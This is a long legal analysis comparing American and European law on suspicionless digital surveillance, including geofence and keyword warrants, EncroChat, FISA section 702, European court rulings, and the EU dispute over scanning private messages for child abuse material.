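Before the Supreme Court took the case, the Fourth Circuit's judges split seven to seven on whether the police had conducted a search. Judge Berner would have required a warrant for the second and third steps but not the first, according to Venable's *Fourth Circuit Dodges Constitutionality of Geofence Warrants* (2025). That compromise is now hard to maintain because the Supreme Court told the judges to test the warrant at every step.

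A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad (Law360, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*). By 20 October the court had scheduled argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). The Eleventh Circuit and Texas's highest criminal court must also reconsider the issue, because on 30 June the Supreme Court set aside their geofence rulings in light of *Chatrie* (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings*, 2026).

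According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the good-faith exception will probably save Chatrie's conviction, but nobody yet knows whether police can draft a valid geofence warrant at all. The answer still matters even though Google has changed its system, because many other apps, including Starbucks's, collect their users' locations.

### Everyone who typed a phrase

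A keyword warrant orders a search engine to identify everyone who entered certain words. In August 2020 somebody set fire to a house in Denver and killed five members of a Senegalese family. The police had no suspect, but they reasoned that the arsonist had probably looked up the address, so they obtained a warrant for accounts that had searched for it in the 15 days before the fire. Google's response led them to several teenagers, including Gavin Seymour.

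Colorado's Supreme Court ruled on the warrant in *People v. Seymour* (2023). It held that Seymour had a constitutionally protected interest in his search history and that copying it was a seizure. It assumed, without deciding, that the warrant lacked individualised probable cause, but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The court stressed that it was neither approving nor condemning such warrants generally.

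Pennsylvania's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Police investigating a rape had asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address, and the answer led them to John Kurtz. The lead opinion reasoned that people who use an ordinary search engine voluntarily give their searches to the company and cannot expect them to stay private. That reasoning is much weaker after *Chatrie*, although Alito maintained that the third-party doctrine still covers search histories.

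The choice of words determines how many innocent people a keyword warrant affects. Few people have a reason to look up a particular family's address in a particular fortnight, so anyone who did so deserves some attention. A warrant for everyone who searched for "how to start a fire" would mainly identify people with innocent reasons, such as campers. But even a warrant for a rare phrase can expose an innocent estate agent or worried relative, and a search history can reveal thoughts a person has told no one.

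### The users of one phone network

The EncroChat operation went further and took the content of messages. EncroChat sold modified phones that sent encrypted messages to one another. A phone cost about €1,000, plus €1,500 for six months' service, and the user could wipe it by entering a code. French police kept finding these phones in drug investigations and traced the company's servers to Roubaix, in northern France.

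From April 2020, French investigators used a fake update, with a court's authorisation, to install software on EncroChat phones. The software copied stored messages and then new ones as users wrote them. The operation reached 32,477 of 66,134 registered users, in 122 countries. According to Europol, it had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide by June 2023.

French investigators believed most of the users were criminals, but they did not have evidence against each one before they copied the messages. A Berlin court trying a man on drug charges doubted that German prosecutors could lawfully obtain such data and referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

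The Court ruled on 30 April 2024 that a prosecutor could ask another member state for evidence that state already held. EU law did not require specific facts linking each user to a serious crime, unless national law required them for a similar transfer within Germany. The Court also held that a state must notify another state when it intercepts the communications of people there, and that a criminal court must disregard evidence likely to have a decisive influence if the defendant cannot effectively comment on it. It left the French courts to decide whether the original French operation was lawful.

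The ruling therefore allows prosecutors to use messages collected without individual suspicion, as long as somebody can challenge the evidence later. This protects a defendant better than it protects an innocent user, who may never learn that the police copied his messages.

Buying an EncroChat phone was at least some evidence of crime. If, say, 80% of the customers were drug dealers, a randomly chosen customer was far more likely to be one than a randomly chosen WhatsApp user. The same reasoning cannot justify copying everyone's messages on an ordinary service, because using such a service is almost no evidence of crime. Even on EncroChat, a lawyer or a businessman worried about spies had the same claim to privacy as Ybarra had in the bar.

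### Filtering traffic for chosen accounts

American intelligence agencies conduct another kind of mass filtering under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. They may target non-Americans outside the country without an individual warrant. A special court approves the general categories and procedures, usually once a year, and analysts choose the targets. The government counted 291,824 targets in 2024.

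The agencies look for identifiers such as an email address or a phone number. They obtain some messages from companies such as Google, and others from equipment that filters traffic on the internet's main cables. Like hash-matching, this filtering checks many people's communications and keeps only the matches. But it selects messages to or from a chosen account, whereas a hash list selects illegal content regardless of who sent it. An analyst can choose an account because the target is likely to have foreign intelligence information, even without suspecting the target of a crime.

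The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to a target, and the FBI can search it for their names. The FBI made 57,094 searches for Americans' data in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. Earlier searches concerned Agron Hasbajrami, a legal resident of Brooklyn whom agents arrested in 2011 on his way to join a terrorist group. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the collection of his emails was lawful, but that later searches of the database needed their own justification.

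Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall then ruled, in a decision made public in January 2025, that the FBI should have obtained a warrant for those searches. She rejected the government's argument that agents may freely search whatever they have lawfully collected, but admitted the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. The same reasoning could apply to scanning if the police kept a database of flagged conversations and later searched it for someone who had merely received a message, because a lawful reason to obtain one person's conversation does not automatically justify investigating everyone else in it.

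In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a general requirement to get a warrant for such searches by a vote of 212 to 212. Congress then renewed section 702 for two years, until April 2026. Expiry does not immediately stop the collection, because the law allows approvals the special court has already given to run to their own end dates.

### A warrant for private messages

Suppose a 13-year-old girl tells her mother that someone from a group chat for young goalkeepers sent her a private message asking for a sexual picture. The girl deleted the conversation and does not remember the username, but she knows the message arrived on Tuesday between 7 and 9 pm. The group has 40 members, mostly children and coaches, and the provider can read the messages.

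A warrant for all the private messages of all 40 members would repeat the mistake in *Ybarra*, because most of them are connected with the crime only by being in the same group. The detective should first ask for a list of the group members who sent the girl a private message during those two hours, without the messages' content. The detective's sworn account of what the girl remembers gives the judge a good reason to think the offender is on that list.

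Suppose the list has four accounts. Two belong to teammates, one belongs to a coach, and somebody opened the fourth six days earlier. If nothing distinguished them, each would have a 25% chance of being the offender's, and reading all four would expose three innocent people. The detective therefore asks the judge for records of whom the fourth account contacted, again without the content of the messages. From these she learns that someone used the account to write to 11 other girls in the group on the same evening. She now has facts specific to one account and can apply to read its messages.

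The warrant for those messages would have to specify:

- the account, by the provider's identification number;
- the conversations, limited to those with the 12 girls;
- the period, from the day the account was opened to the day of the warrant;
- the offence, and the evidence officers may take, such as requests for sexual pictures and details that identify the sender;
- what happens to everything else, for example that officers must seal it and may not search it for other crimes without a new warrant.

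If she also wanted to read future messages as they arrived, federal wiretap law would require her to explain why ordinary methods had failed or were unlikely to work, and would limit the order to 30 days at a time.

Suppose the girl had saved a picture that the man sent her. The detective might want to find other victims by asking the provider which accounts had received the same file in the past month. The provider would have to check all its users' files against the picture's hash, much as it does in a scan, but only once and for a single picture that the judge could examine. This warrant would be void under the reasoning in *Smith* because it names no user. It could be valid under Kerr's approach, since the picture and the month limit it tightly, and *Chatrie* does not settle the question.

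## How European courts judge surveillance without suspicion

European courts ask whether a measure interferes with private life or correspondence and, if it does, whether the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate. European law has no single equivalent of probable cause, and suspicion of a particular person is one part of this assessment. An order to copy one suspected trafficker's messages is fairly easy to justify because it affects few other people. A law under which the state copies everyone's messages needs some other justification, such as an exceptional threat.

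Two international courts apply this test. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, all of which have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law and can strike down EU legislation that breaches the Charter. Under the Charter, a law that limits a right is also invalid if it fails to respect the right's "essence", a core that the state may not take away for any purpose, including solving crimes.

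### Tapping a suspect and tapping a cable

Roman Zakharov, a Russian magazine editor, complained that mobile operators had to install equipment that let the security service listen to any call. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let him challenge the law itself, because it affected every phone user and gave none of them an effective way to complain. The court ruled that whoever authorises a phone tap must be able to verify that facts support a reasonable suspicion against the person concerned. The authorisation must also identify a specific person or a single set of premises.

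The European Court of Human Rights noted that Russian law did not instruct judges to check for reasonable suspicion. Some judges had authorised the police to intercept every phone call in the area of a crime. This went further than an American tower dump, which does not include the conversations. The court applied similar reasoning to computers in *Ivashchenko v. Russia* (2018), where customs officers had copied a photojournalist's data on his return from Abkhazia. It found a violation because the officers could copy the data without a reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing.

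Six years after *Zakharov*, the same court accepted surveillance that begins without a suspect. Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013 that GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, was copying traffic from internet cables, and campaign groups complained. The court divided the process into four stages, which The Data Brief's *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021) lists as interception and initial retention, filtering, examination, and continued retention and use. The interference with privacy grows at each stage. Copying a message and soon discarding it affects the sender much less than having an analyst read and file it.

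The safeguards therefore have to cover every stage. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each step, and an independent body must supervise the operation and review it afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that British law failed this test because a minister had approved the warrants, the applications did not state the categories of search terms, and analysts needed no prior internal authorisation to search for an identifiable person.

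The rulings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Police who want to tap a phone usually have an offence and a suspect, so a judge can ask what connects the two. An agency looking for an unknown foreign spy has no suspect yet. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Bulk Surveillance* explains that bulk interception can help the authorities decide whom to target. The Strasbourg court considered reasonable suspicion less relevant to that task and required other protections instead, including extra justification when an analyst searches for a particular person.

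Scanning messages for abuse images checks everyone, like the interception in *Big Brother Watch*, but its purpose is to find evidence for the police, as in *Zakharov*. Supporters can point out that the Strasbourg court listed child sexual exploitation among the threats states face from people who communicate undetected. But to rely on *Big Brother Watch*, a government would have to persuade the judges to extend a rule for foreign intelligence to domestic criminal investigations, where they have insisted on suspicion.

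### Decrypting six accounts

In July 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activities. The order listed their phone numbers and referred to six court decisions. Telegram refused, saying that the users had switched on end-to-end encryption and that it could comply only by creating a backdoor that would weaken encryption for everyone. Russian courts fined the company and ordered the app blocked.

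Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user in Barnaul, challenged the order with 34 other people. Russian courts dismissed their complaint, but he won at the European Court of Human Rights in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). The judges held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing providers to weaken the protection of all their users. They reached this conclusion even though the order targeted six specific suspects. Under the ruling, a state with good reason to read one person's messages must still use a method that does not expose everyone else's.

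The Russian government offered nothing to refute Telegram's technical argument, so the finding rests on one-sided evidence. A government that could show how to decrypt one account safely might get a different result.

The same Russian law made companies store the content of all messages for six months and data about those messages for a year. It also gave the security service direct remote access. The court objected that this affected all users "even in the absence of a reasonable suspicion". It concluded that generalised access to content without sufficient safeguards impairs the essence of the right to private life.

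### Records of everyone's calls

The EU Court developed its rules mainly in cases about traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. A 2006 EU directive required telecoms companies to keep this data on all their customers for six months to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court declared the directive invalid, partly because it applied to people without even a remote link to serious crime.

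After that ruling, the Swedish company Tele2 stopped keeping the data, and Sweden's regulator told it to resume. The dispute led to *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), in which the Court held that a member state may not impose general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. The state may order targeted retention, such as for groups of people or places that objective evidence connects with serious crime. In a criminal case, police may generally access only the data of people they suspect of committing a serious crime or being implicated in one. A court or independent body must normally approve the request first.

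The Strasbourg court has also restricted the use of retained records. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it found a violation in *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, another case on retained communications data, two days after *Podchasov*.

Content receives stronger protection. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU Court struck down the decision that had allowed such transfers. It said that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, it had found that the directive left that essence intact because it did not permit access to content.

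### Computers that check every user or passenger

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned a practice closer to message scanning. A French law allowed the authorities to make telecoms companies run automated checks on everyone's traffic and location data, looking for patterns that might indicate terrorism. The EU Court called this a particularly serious interference because it covered people with no connection to terrorism, but allowed it when the state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The checks may last only as long as strictly necessary, and a court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review the decision to use them. The criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone.

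Two years later, *Ligue des droits humains* concerned an EU directive under which airlines send passengers' names, itineraries and payment details to the authorities. Computers compare these details with police databases and with criteria set in advance. Human reviewers found that at least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. An American judge would struggle to find probable cause in such a flag. The EU Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly, and relied heavily on the rule that a person must check every match.

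The Court also excluded self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention or review. It was concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the result difficult for the passenger to challenge. For flights within the EU, it allowed checks on every flight only when a state faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, the state must limit checks to routes, travel patterns or airports where specific indications justify them.

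### From an IP address to a name

In April 2024, on the same day as its EncroChat judgment, the EU Court relaxed its rules for IP addresses. The case concerned a French agency that sends warnings to people who share films and music illegally. Copyright holders collect the IP addresses of computers on file-sharing networks, and the agency asks internet companies who was using each address.

In 2020, the Court allowed states to require the retention of everyone's IP addresses only for serious purposes, such as fighting serious crime. It later accepted retention for fighting crime in general, as long as companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can build a detailed picture of a person's life. An agency normally needs no prior court approval to find out who was using an address, but it does need approval before linking a name to several works if the combination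 could reveal intimate details, such as the person's sexual interests or political opinions.

The ruling helps the police after a scan has produced a flag. They may have an illegal image and an IP address, as the detective in the Lowers case did, and need the subscriber's name. The ruling supports the scan itself much less, because an IP address reveals very little about what someone wrote.

### Germany's higher thresholds

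Germany's Federal Constitutional Court often requires a concrete danger, meaning facts that make harm sufficiently likely in the particular case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police compared records from universities, residents' registers and other sources to find undiscovered terrorists. They looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and had links to certain countries. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, the police collected data on about 5.2 million people. As far as the court could establish, the searches uncovered no terrorist "sleepers".

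A Moroccan student challenged the search and won in 2006. The court held that the police may screen data in this way only if there is a concrete danger to an important interest, such as a person's life or the security of the state. The general threat of terrorism since 2001 was not enough. This test is stricter than proportionality sometimes appears to be, because even the possibility of extremely serious harm could not make up for the lack of specific facts.

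In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse their own databases automatically. It held that combining data can be a new interference even if the police obtained every item lawfully, because the software may reveal something that no single record contained. The more data the software uses and the more complex its methods, the stronger the grounds the police need. By that reasoning, comparing one file with a fixed list is less intrusive than using a classifier to interpret a whole conversation.

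In June 2025, the court ruled that police, even when they have a suspect, may not install spyware on a phone to intercept messages when investigating offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less.

### What the governments' own lawyers advised

In 2022 the European Commission proposed detection orders, which would require a provider to search its service for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for grooming. A court or independent authority could issue an order if there was evidence of a significant risk that abusers would use the service. The order would cover everyone using the service for up to 24 months, or 12 months for grooming.

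The Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the EU's governments meet, asked its lawyers whether such scanning of private messages was legal. Their *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2023) warned of serious risks on three grounds, the first of which was a lack of clarity. The proposal required "sufficiently reliable" technology without stating an acceptable error rate, and it let providers choose the tools. A judge could hardly assess the intrusion in advance if one provider might use exact matching and another an error-prone classifier.

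The lawyers also saw a serious risk that orders would compromise the essence of the right to privacy. The proposal required software to extract only what was necessary to detect abuse, but it would still have to examine every user's messages to find the illegal ones. Germany's highest court had reasoned similarly about number plates in 2018.

On proportionality, they argued that the EU Court was "rather unlikely" to allow content screening to fight child abuse, because it had allowed automated screening of everyone's traffic data only to protect national security. Content is more sensitive than traffic data, and child abuse, though extremely serious, is not a threat to national security.

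The lawyers also rejected the argument that an order is targeted if it covers only one company, because the evidence would link the crime to the service and not to its users. A woman who chose the service because her book club did would therefore be in the same position as an abuser. Offenders could also move to another app, so authorities would have to extend the orders until they covered nearly every service. The lawyers advised that if the Council kept private messages in the law, it should limit orders to people reasonably suspected of involvement in child sexual abuse or at least indirectly connected with it.

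The advice is significant because it came from lawyers for the governments considering the law, but it does not bind any court. The lawyers also acknowledged that the EU Court had never directly considered compulsory scanning of message content, since neither the EU nor any member state had enacted it.

Data-protection authorities had reached a similar conclusion the year before. In *Joint Opinion 4/2022* (EDPB-EDPS, 2022), the EU's data-protection supervisor and a board representing the national authorities warned that the proposal could lead to indiscriminate scanning of almost all electronic communications. They considered general scanning for grooming disproportionate and had similar concerns about scanning for new images, because the technology relies on probabilities and makes mistakes. They also warned that scanning on users' devices could substantially weaken confidentiality. In May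 2026 Germany's data-protection authorities, through the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026), urged the EU to permanently abandon suspicionless scanning.

### The duty to protect children

Supporters of scanning answer that children also have rights that European states must protect. Their main authority is *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). In 1999 somebody posted an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, saying he wanted an intimate relationship with a boy of his age or older. The advertisement included his picture and a link to his web page. The boy found out when a man wrote to him suggesting they meet.

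The police asked the internet provider to identify the person who had posted the advertisement, but it refused. The Finnish courts held that they could not order the provider to answer because the law protected confidentiality for that type of offence. The Strasbourg court found that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life. It held that the confidentiality of communications must sometimes yield to the prevention of crime and the protection of others, and that a state must make effective investigation possible.

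In Europe, a government that made it impossible to identify child abusers could violate human rights. American constitutional law largely lacks this principle, and the Fourth Amendment does not oblige the government to catch anyone.

*K.U.* does not, however, establish a duty to scan everyone's messages. The police already had a victim, an offence and a particular advertisement, and needed only one person's name. The EU Court has held that the duty to act effectively against crimes, including crimes against children, cannot justify retaining the traffic and location data of people who have no connection with crime. The Council's lawyers relied on that ruling. A supporter of scanning would have to explain why the duty can justify checking the content of messages when it cannot justify recording who called whom.

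The EU Court's ranking of threats is hard to defend. Under its case law, a government may screen everyone's traffic data because it foresees a terrorist attack, but not because thousands of children are being abused. Yet the Court itself calls child sexual exploitation "inherently and indisputably extremely serious", and a child's need for help may be much more immediate than the state's need for protection.

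The Court distinguishes threats to national security from serious crime because a threat to national security must arise from concrete circumstances, while the risk of serious crime is permanent. If that permanent risk justified screening everybody, the screening would never have to end. The U.S. Supreme Court had a similar concern about the drug roadblocks in *Edmond*. The distinction is a sensible way to limit how long surveillance lasts, but not a good measure of how much a victim needs help.

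### The case for a narrow scan

Staff of the European Commission (2023) replied to the Council's lawyers three weeks later in a paper that did not represent the Commission's official position. They stressed that a court would have to assess each case diligently and objectively before issuing a detection order. They too were unsure whether such orders would be lawful, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission cannot conclude “with absolute certainty” that detection orders are compatible*.

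DOT Europe's *Prevention and combating CSA* (2024), a legal opinion for an industry association, treats the distinction between known images, new images and grooming as crucial, and raises concerns about the accuracy of tools for detecting the last two. This suggests a narrower law than the one the Council's lawyers considered. For example, such a law could let a judge order one provider to spend six months comparing photographs with a list of confirmed abuse images. Independent auditors would check the list, the software would discard everything that didn't match, and a trained reviewer would open each match before anyone reported it.

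Such a law would answer most of the objection about clarity, because it specifies the technology and could set a maximum error rate. It would also weaken the argument about essence, because the EU Court's statement in *Schrems* concerned laws that let public authorities see the content of communications, and here they would see only confirmed matches. *Fundamental rights assessment of the framework for detection orders*, a study from the University of Amsterdam, however, concludes from the case law that indiscriminate analysis of confidential communications affects the essence of these rights. The Court could accept that reading, but in *Schrems* it did not have to decide whether a program that reveals nothing about lawful messages gives the authorities access to them.

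Proportionality would remain the main difficulty. Supporters could cite *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court accepted automated checks on every passenger entering or leaving the EU to fight terrorism and other serious crime. But a flight record contains much less than a private message, and the directive in that case covers only crimes connected to air travel. The Court also allows states to target data retention at places where serious crime is especially likely, such as airports and railway stations, and supporters could compare a high-risk service to such a place. That comparison is fair for a small chatroom where users regularly exchange abuse images, but unconvincing for a messaging app that most of the population uses.

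The law would also have to be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well. This is hard to show because the figures on convictions and identified children are incomplete. A government would have a much better case than the Commission had in 2023 if it had good evidence that matching finds offenders whom undercover work and user reports miss.

Scanning with classifiers is unlikely to survive the Court's review. A provider could avoid the ban on self-learning systems by keeping the model fixed and having people approve each update, but the Court's concern about flags that nobody can explain would remain. Human reviewers would correct many of the errors, as they do with air passenger data, but they would have to read lawful conversations to do it. Using a classifier to check every chat for grooming would therefore be the hardest kind of scanning to defend.

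### When the company chooses to scan

The EU's temporary permission for voluntary scanning was an exception to its rules on the confidentiality of messages. Companies using it still needed a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The European Data Protection Supervisor reported in *Opinion 7/2026* (2026), published before the exception lapsed that April, that companies were relying on at least three legal bases.

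Two of those bases look weak after a 2023 judgment involving Meta. The EU Court held that a social network cannot invoke the protection of someone's life in a purely abstract and preventive way, and that a commercial company generally has no legitimate interest of its own in collecting data to help the police. The EDPS therefore recommended that the law give providers a defined task in the public interest. This would clarify the legal basis, but in the United States a similar change could bring a company closer to being an agent of the state.

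The supervisor also objected that the exception gave companies very broad discretion and contained no effective safeguards against general monitoring. He suggested that companies could first use less intrusive data to select communications more likely to contain illegal material, and scan only those. A company might, for example, scan messages from an adult's new account that has contacted 40 unconnected children in one evening. Most users' messages would not be scanned, but the company would still have to analyse everyone's contacts.

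GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, sued Meta on behalf of a Facebook user who had experienced abuse and was afraid to discuss it on Messenger. According to GFF's *Chat control on Facebook*, the lawsuit aims to stop Meta from scanning his messages and to have the courts review the EU exception under the Charter. GFF cites Ninon Colneric, a former judge of the EU Court, who concluded that the existing scanning options violate fundamental rights.

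Patrick Breyer brought a similar case in Kiel, Germany. According to Breyer, in *Pirate lawsuit*, the regional court rejected it on formal grounds and suggested that he could avoid the scanning by turning on end-to-end encryption. He announced an appeal. The court's suggestion is little help to people whose service has no encrypted option, and the court did not decide whether scanning everyone else was lawful.

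### The American and European tests compared

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers protection | A search or seizure. Courts may decide that a check revealing only contraband is not a search. | Any interference with private life, communications or personal data. An automatic check can count even if it finds nothing. |
| Whom the rules bind | The government and private parties acting for it. | States and EU institutions, and also companies, through privacy and data-protection law. |
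| What suspicion the state needs | Usually probable cause for a warrant, and reasonable suspicion for a brief stop. | Reasonable suspicion of a person for a targeted phone tap. For retaining traffic and location data to fight serious crime, at least an indirect link between the people affected and the crime. |
| What can replace suspicion | A special need beyond ordinary law enforcement. Police may also repeat a private party's search without a warrant. | Safeguards at every stage for bulk foreign intelligence, or a serious threat to national security for screening traffic data. States may also require companies to keep less sensitive data, such as IP addresses, on everyone. |

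## The EU dispute over limiting detection to suspects

In 2023 the Council's lawyers advised the EU's governments that orders to scan private messages should cover only people with at least an indirect connection to child sexual abuse. The proposed orders are part of the Commission's 2022 proposal for a Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which opponents call Chat Control. The European Parliament and the Council must agree on one text before the proposal can become law, and they still disagree about whether companies may scan the messages of people nobody suspects.

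Much of the proposed law is less controversial than its rules on detection. It would create an EU Centre, an agency that keeps the lists of known abuse images and receives companies' reports. By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed on almost everything about the Centre, according to the Council of the EU's note of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The detection rules were the hardest part left to negotiate.

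### Three drafts

The Commission's proposed detection orders would require suspicion of a service rather than of a person. To obtain an order for known abuse images, a national authority would have to show that people had shared such images on the service to an appreciable extent in the past 12 months and were likely to continue despite the provider's precautions. An order about grooming would apply to all conversations that include a child, and only to those.

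Under the Parliament's position of November 2023, detection orders would target suspected users instead of risky services. A judge could order a provider to search the messages of individuals or of a specific group, such as the subscribers to one channel. The order would require "reasonable grounds of suspicion for a link, even an indirect one", with abuse material, according to the text quoted in an earlier Council of the EU note dated 26 May 2026. It would also have to be temporary and a last resort, according to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a digest of the negotiations by the online community anoni.net.

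The Council's position of 26 November 2025 contains no detection orders. Companies could choose to scan, and the temporary exception that allows this would become permanent.

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be under suspicion | No user. The service must present a significant risk. | Individual users or a specific group | Nobody |
| Of what | People use the service for child sexual abuse to an appreciable extent. | A link, even an indirect one, with abuse material | – |
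| Who decides | A court or independent administrative authority | A judge | The provider |
| What the provider looks for | Known images, new images and grooming | Known and new images | Known images, new images and grooming |
| Whose messages it may search | Everyone's, or for grooming, all conversations that include a child | Those of the users in the order | Any user's |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | Excluded | Excluded |

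The governments gave up compulsory scanning because they could not agree on it. Denmark held the Council's six-month rotating Presidency in the second half of 2025. In a note to the other governments, it mentioned doubts about cybersecurity and the accuracy of the technology, and concluded that the chances of agreeing on compulsory detection within a reasonable time seemed exhausted. Pingen, writing in the legal journal eucrim, names the German government among the main objectors.

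Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content* reports that some diplomats thought the new draft removed most of the added value of the Commission's proposal, but accepted the draft because it secured the future of voluntary scanning. Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for home affairs, told a parliamentary committee that he was disappointed, according to Agence Europe's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*.

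Critics doubted that scanning would stay voluntary. The campaign site Reclaim the Net, quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), argued that the Council's text would reward services that scanned and penalise those that did not. That objection has since weakened. In June 2026, according to a second Council of the EU note of 22 June, the Presidency asked governments to delete the system for ranking services by risk because it had served the general detection orders that neither the Parliament nor the Council wanted. Providers that find a risk would still have to reduce it. The Presidency wanted to list scanning as one way to do so, but providers could choose another.

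### A group with three offenders

Suppose a messaging service with 2 million users and no end-to-end encryption hosts a closed group where 200 people exchange photographs of vintage motorcycles. Three members also use the group to trade abuse images, which they post at night and delete by morning. One night another member sees one and reports the man who posted it, but the other two offenders remain undetected.

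Under the Commission's proposal, one bad group among 2 million users would probably not amount to abuse on an appreciable scale, so there would be no order. If evidence from other groups was enough to justify an order, it would cover the whole service. The software could then find all three men if it recognised their images, but it would also check the messages of the other 1,999,997 users.

Under the Parliament's text, a judge could certainly order a search of the messages of the man in the report, but it is less clear whether the order could cover the whole group. It could not if there must be grounds for suspecting each member. But membership of the group might count as an indirect link with the images, in which case the provider could have to search the messages of 197 innocent people to find three offenders.

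The judge should consider what the group is for. If people had to post an abuse image to join, membership alone would be good evidence against all 200 members. Membership of a motorcycle group is almost no evidence against a person, so the innocent members are in the same position as Ybarra, the customer whom police frisked in a bar.

The phrase "even an indirect one" in the Parliament's draft resembles the EU Court's test for retaining traffic data, and is looser than the Strasbourg court's test for a phone tap in *Zakharov*. The draft would protect most users of the service well, but because of this phrase it could give little protection to people who share a group with an offender.

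Under the Council's text, the provider alone decides whether to scan. It could scan everyone and perhaps find all three men. If it scanned nobody, the police would have to start from the member's report and use their ordinary powers.

Cyprus, which held the Presidency in the first half of 2026, tried to combine the positions. Its compromise, in the Council of the EU note of 26 May, would keep voluntary scanning but add detection orders for "specific users". These orders would require "clear indications", based on lawfully acquired information, that the users were connected with the spread of abuse images or with grooming. The users must also have used the service for child sexual abuse in the past 12 months.

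In the example, such an order could cover the man in the report but not the innocent members, a clearer result than under the Parliament's text. The compromise was looser in other respects. The users would not have to be suspects in the criminal-law sense, and an independent administrative authority could issue the order instead of a judge. An order could last up to 24 months for images or 12 months for grooming.

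Before applying for the order, the national authority would send the provider a draft stating its reasons, the users in question and the list of images to look for. The provider would reply with comments and a plan for carrying out the search, and the EU Centre could comment too. This procedure would give a judge more information about the software than many American warrant applications contain.

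The compromise has a weakness, though, because the "clear indications" could come from the provider's voluntary scans as well as from users' reports. If the provider scanned all 2 million users and found an image that the second offender had posted, the authority could use that match to meet the suspicion requirement and obtain an order against him, even though the scan itself required no suspicion.

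Many governments doubt that orders against particular users would be useful. According to leaked minutes in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), they pointed out that investigators with a suspect already have other tools, such as obtaining his data from the provider and examining it themselves. This is a good objection, because once police know who posted an abuse image, they will usually want to search his home and seize his devices instead of waiting for software to catch him posting another.

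An order would be more useful for the other two offenders, whom the police cannot yet name. But to find them, it would have to cover the whole group, including 197 people against whom there is no evidence. The Parliament's orders would therefore add most to existing police powers where suspicion against each person is weakest.

### The ban on scanning and its exceptions

Voluntary scanning needs an exception because the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications. The directive at first covered traditional telecoms companies, but on 21 December 2020 a new definition in EU telecoms law extended it to webmail and messaging apps. Their providers could then no longer rely on general data-protection law alone to scan messages. A 2021 regulation created a temporary exception, which the Parliament and the Council later extended until 3 April 2026.

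The Commission proposed extending the exception by another two years. On 11 March 2026 the Parliament supported a shorter extension, until August 2027, by 458 votes to 103 with 63 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament supports extending voluntary online child sexual abuse rules*. Birgit Sippel, the German Social Democrat who led the Parliament's work on the extension, supported it as a temporary and strictly limited measure. But the Parliament wanted to allow much less scanning than before, and two rounds of talks with the Council failed. On 26 March the Parliament rejected the extension, and the exception expired eight days later.

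The exception returned after the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, encouraged the governments on 18 June to continue with the proposal, which the Parliament had rejected. According to the Council of the EU note on the two proposals, the Cypriot Presidency warned the governments that continuing would be "without precedent" in the circumstances. The Presidency also feared that reviving the exception would make it harder to reach a compromise on the permanent law.

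The Council adopted its version on 2 July, which moved the proposal to a second reading. At that stage, the Council's text becomes law unless more than half of all members of the Parliament vote to reject or amend it, so an absent member in effect helps the Council. The Parliament amended the text on 9 July, and the Council accepted the amendments on 23 July. They exclude end-to-end encrypted messaging from the law, according to MLex's *Platforms set to regain EU legal basis for voluntary child abuse detection* (2026). CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* notes that the Council said accepting the amendments did not bind it in the talks on the permanent law.

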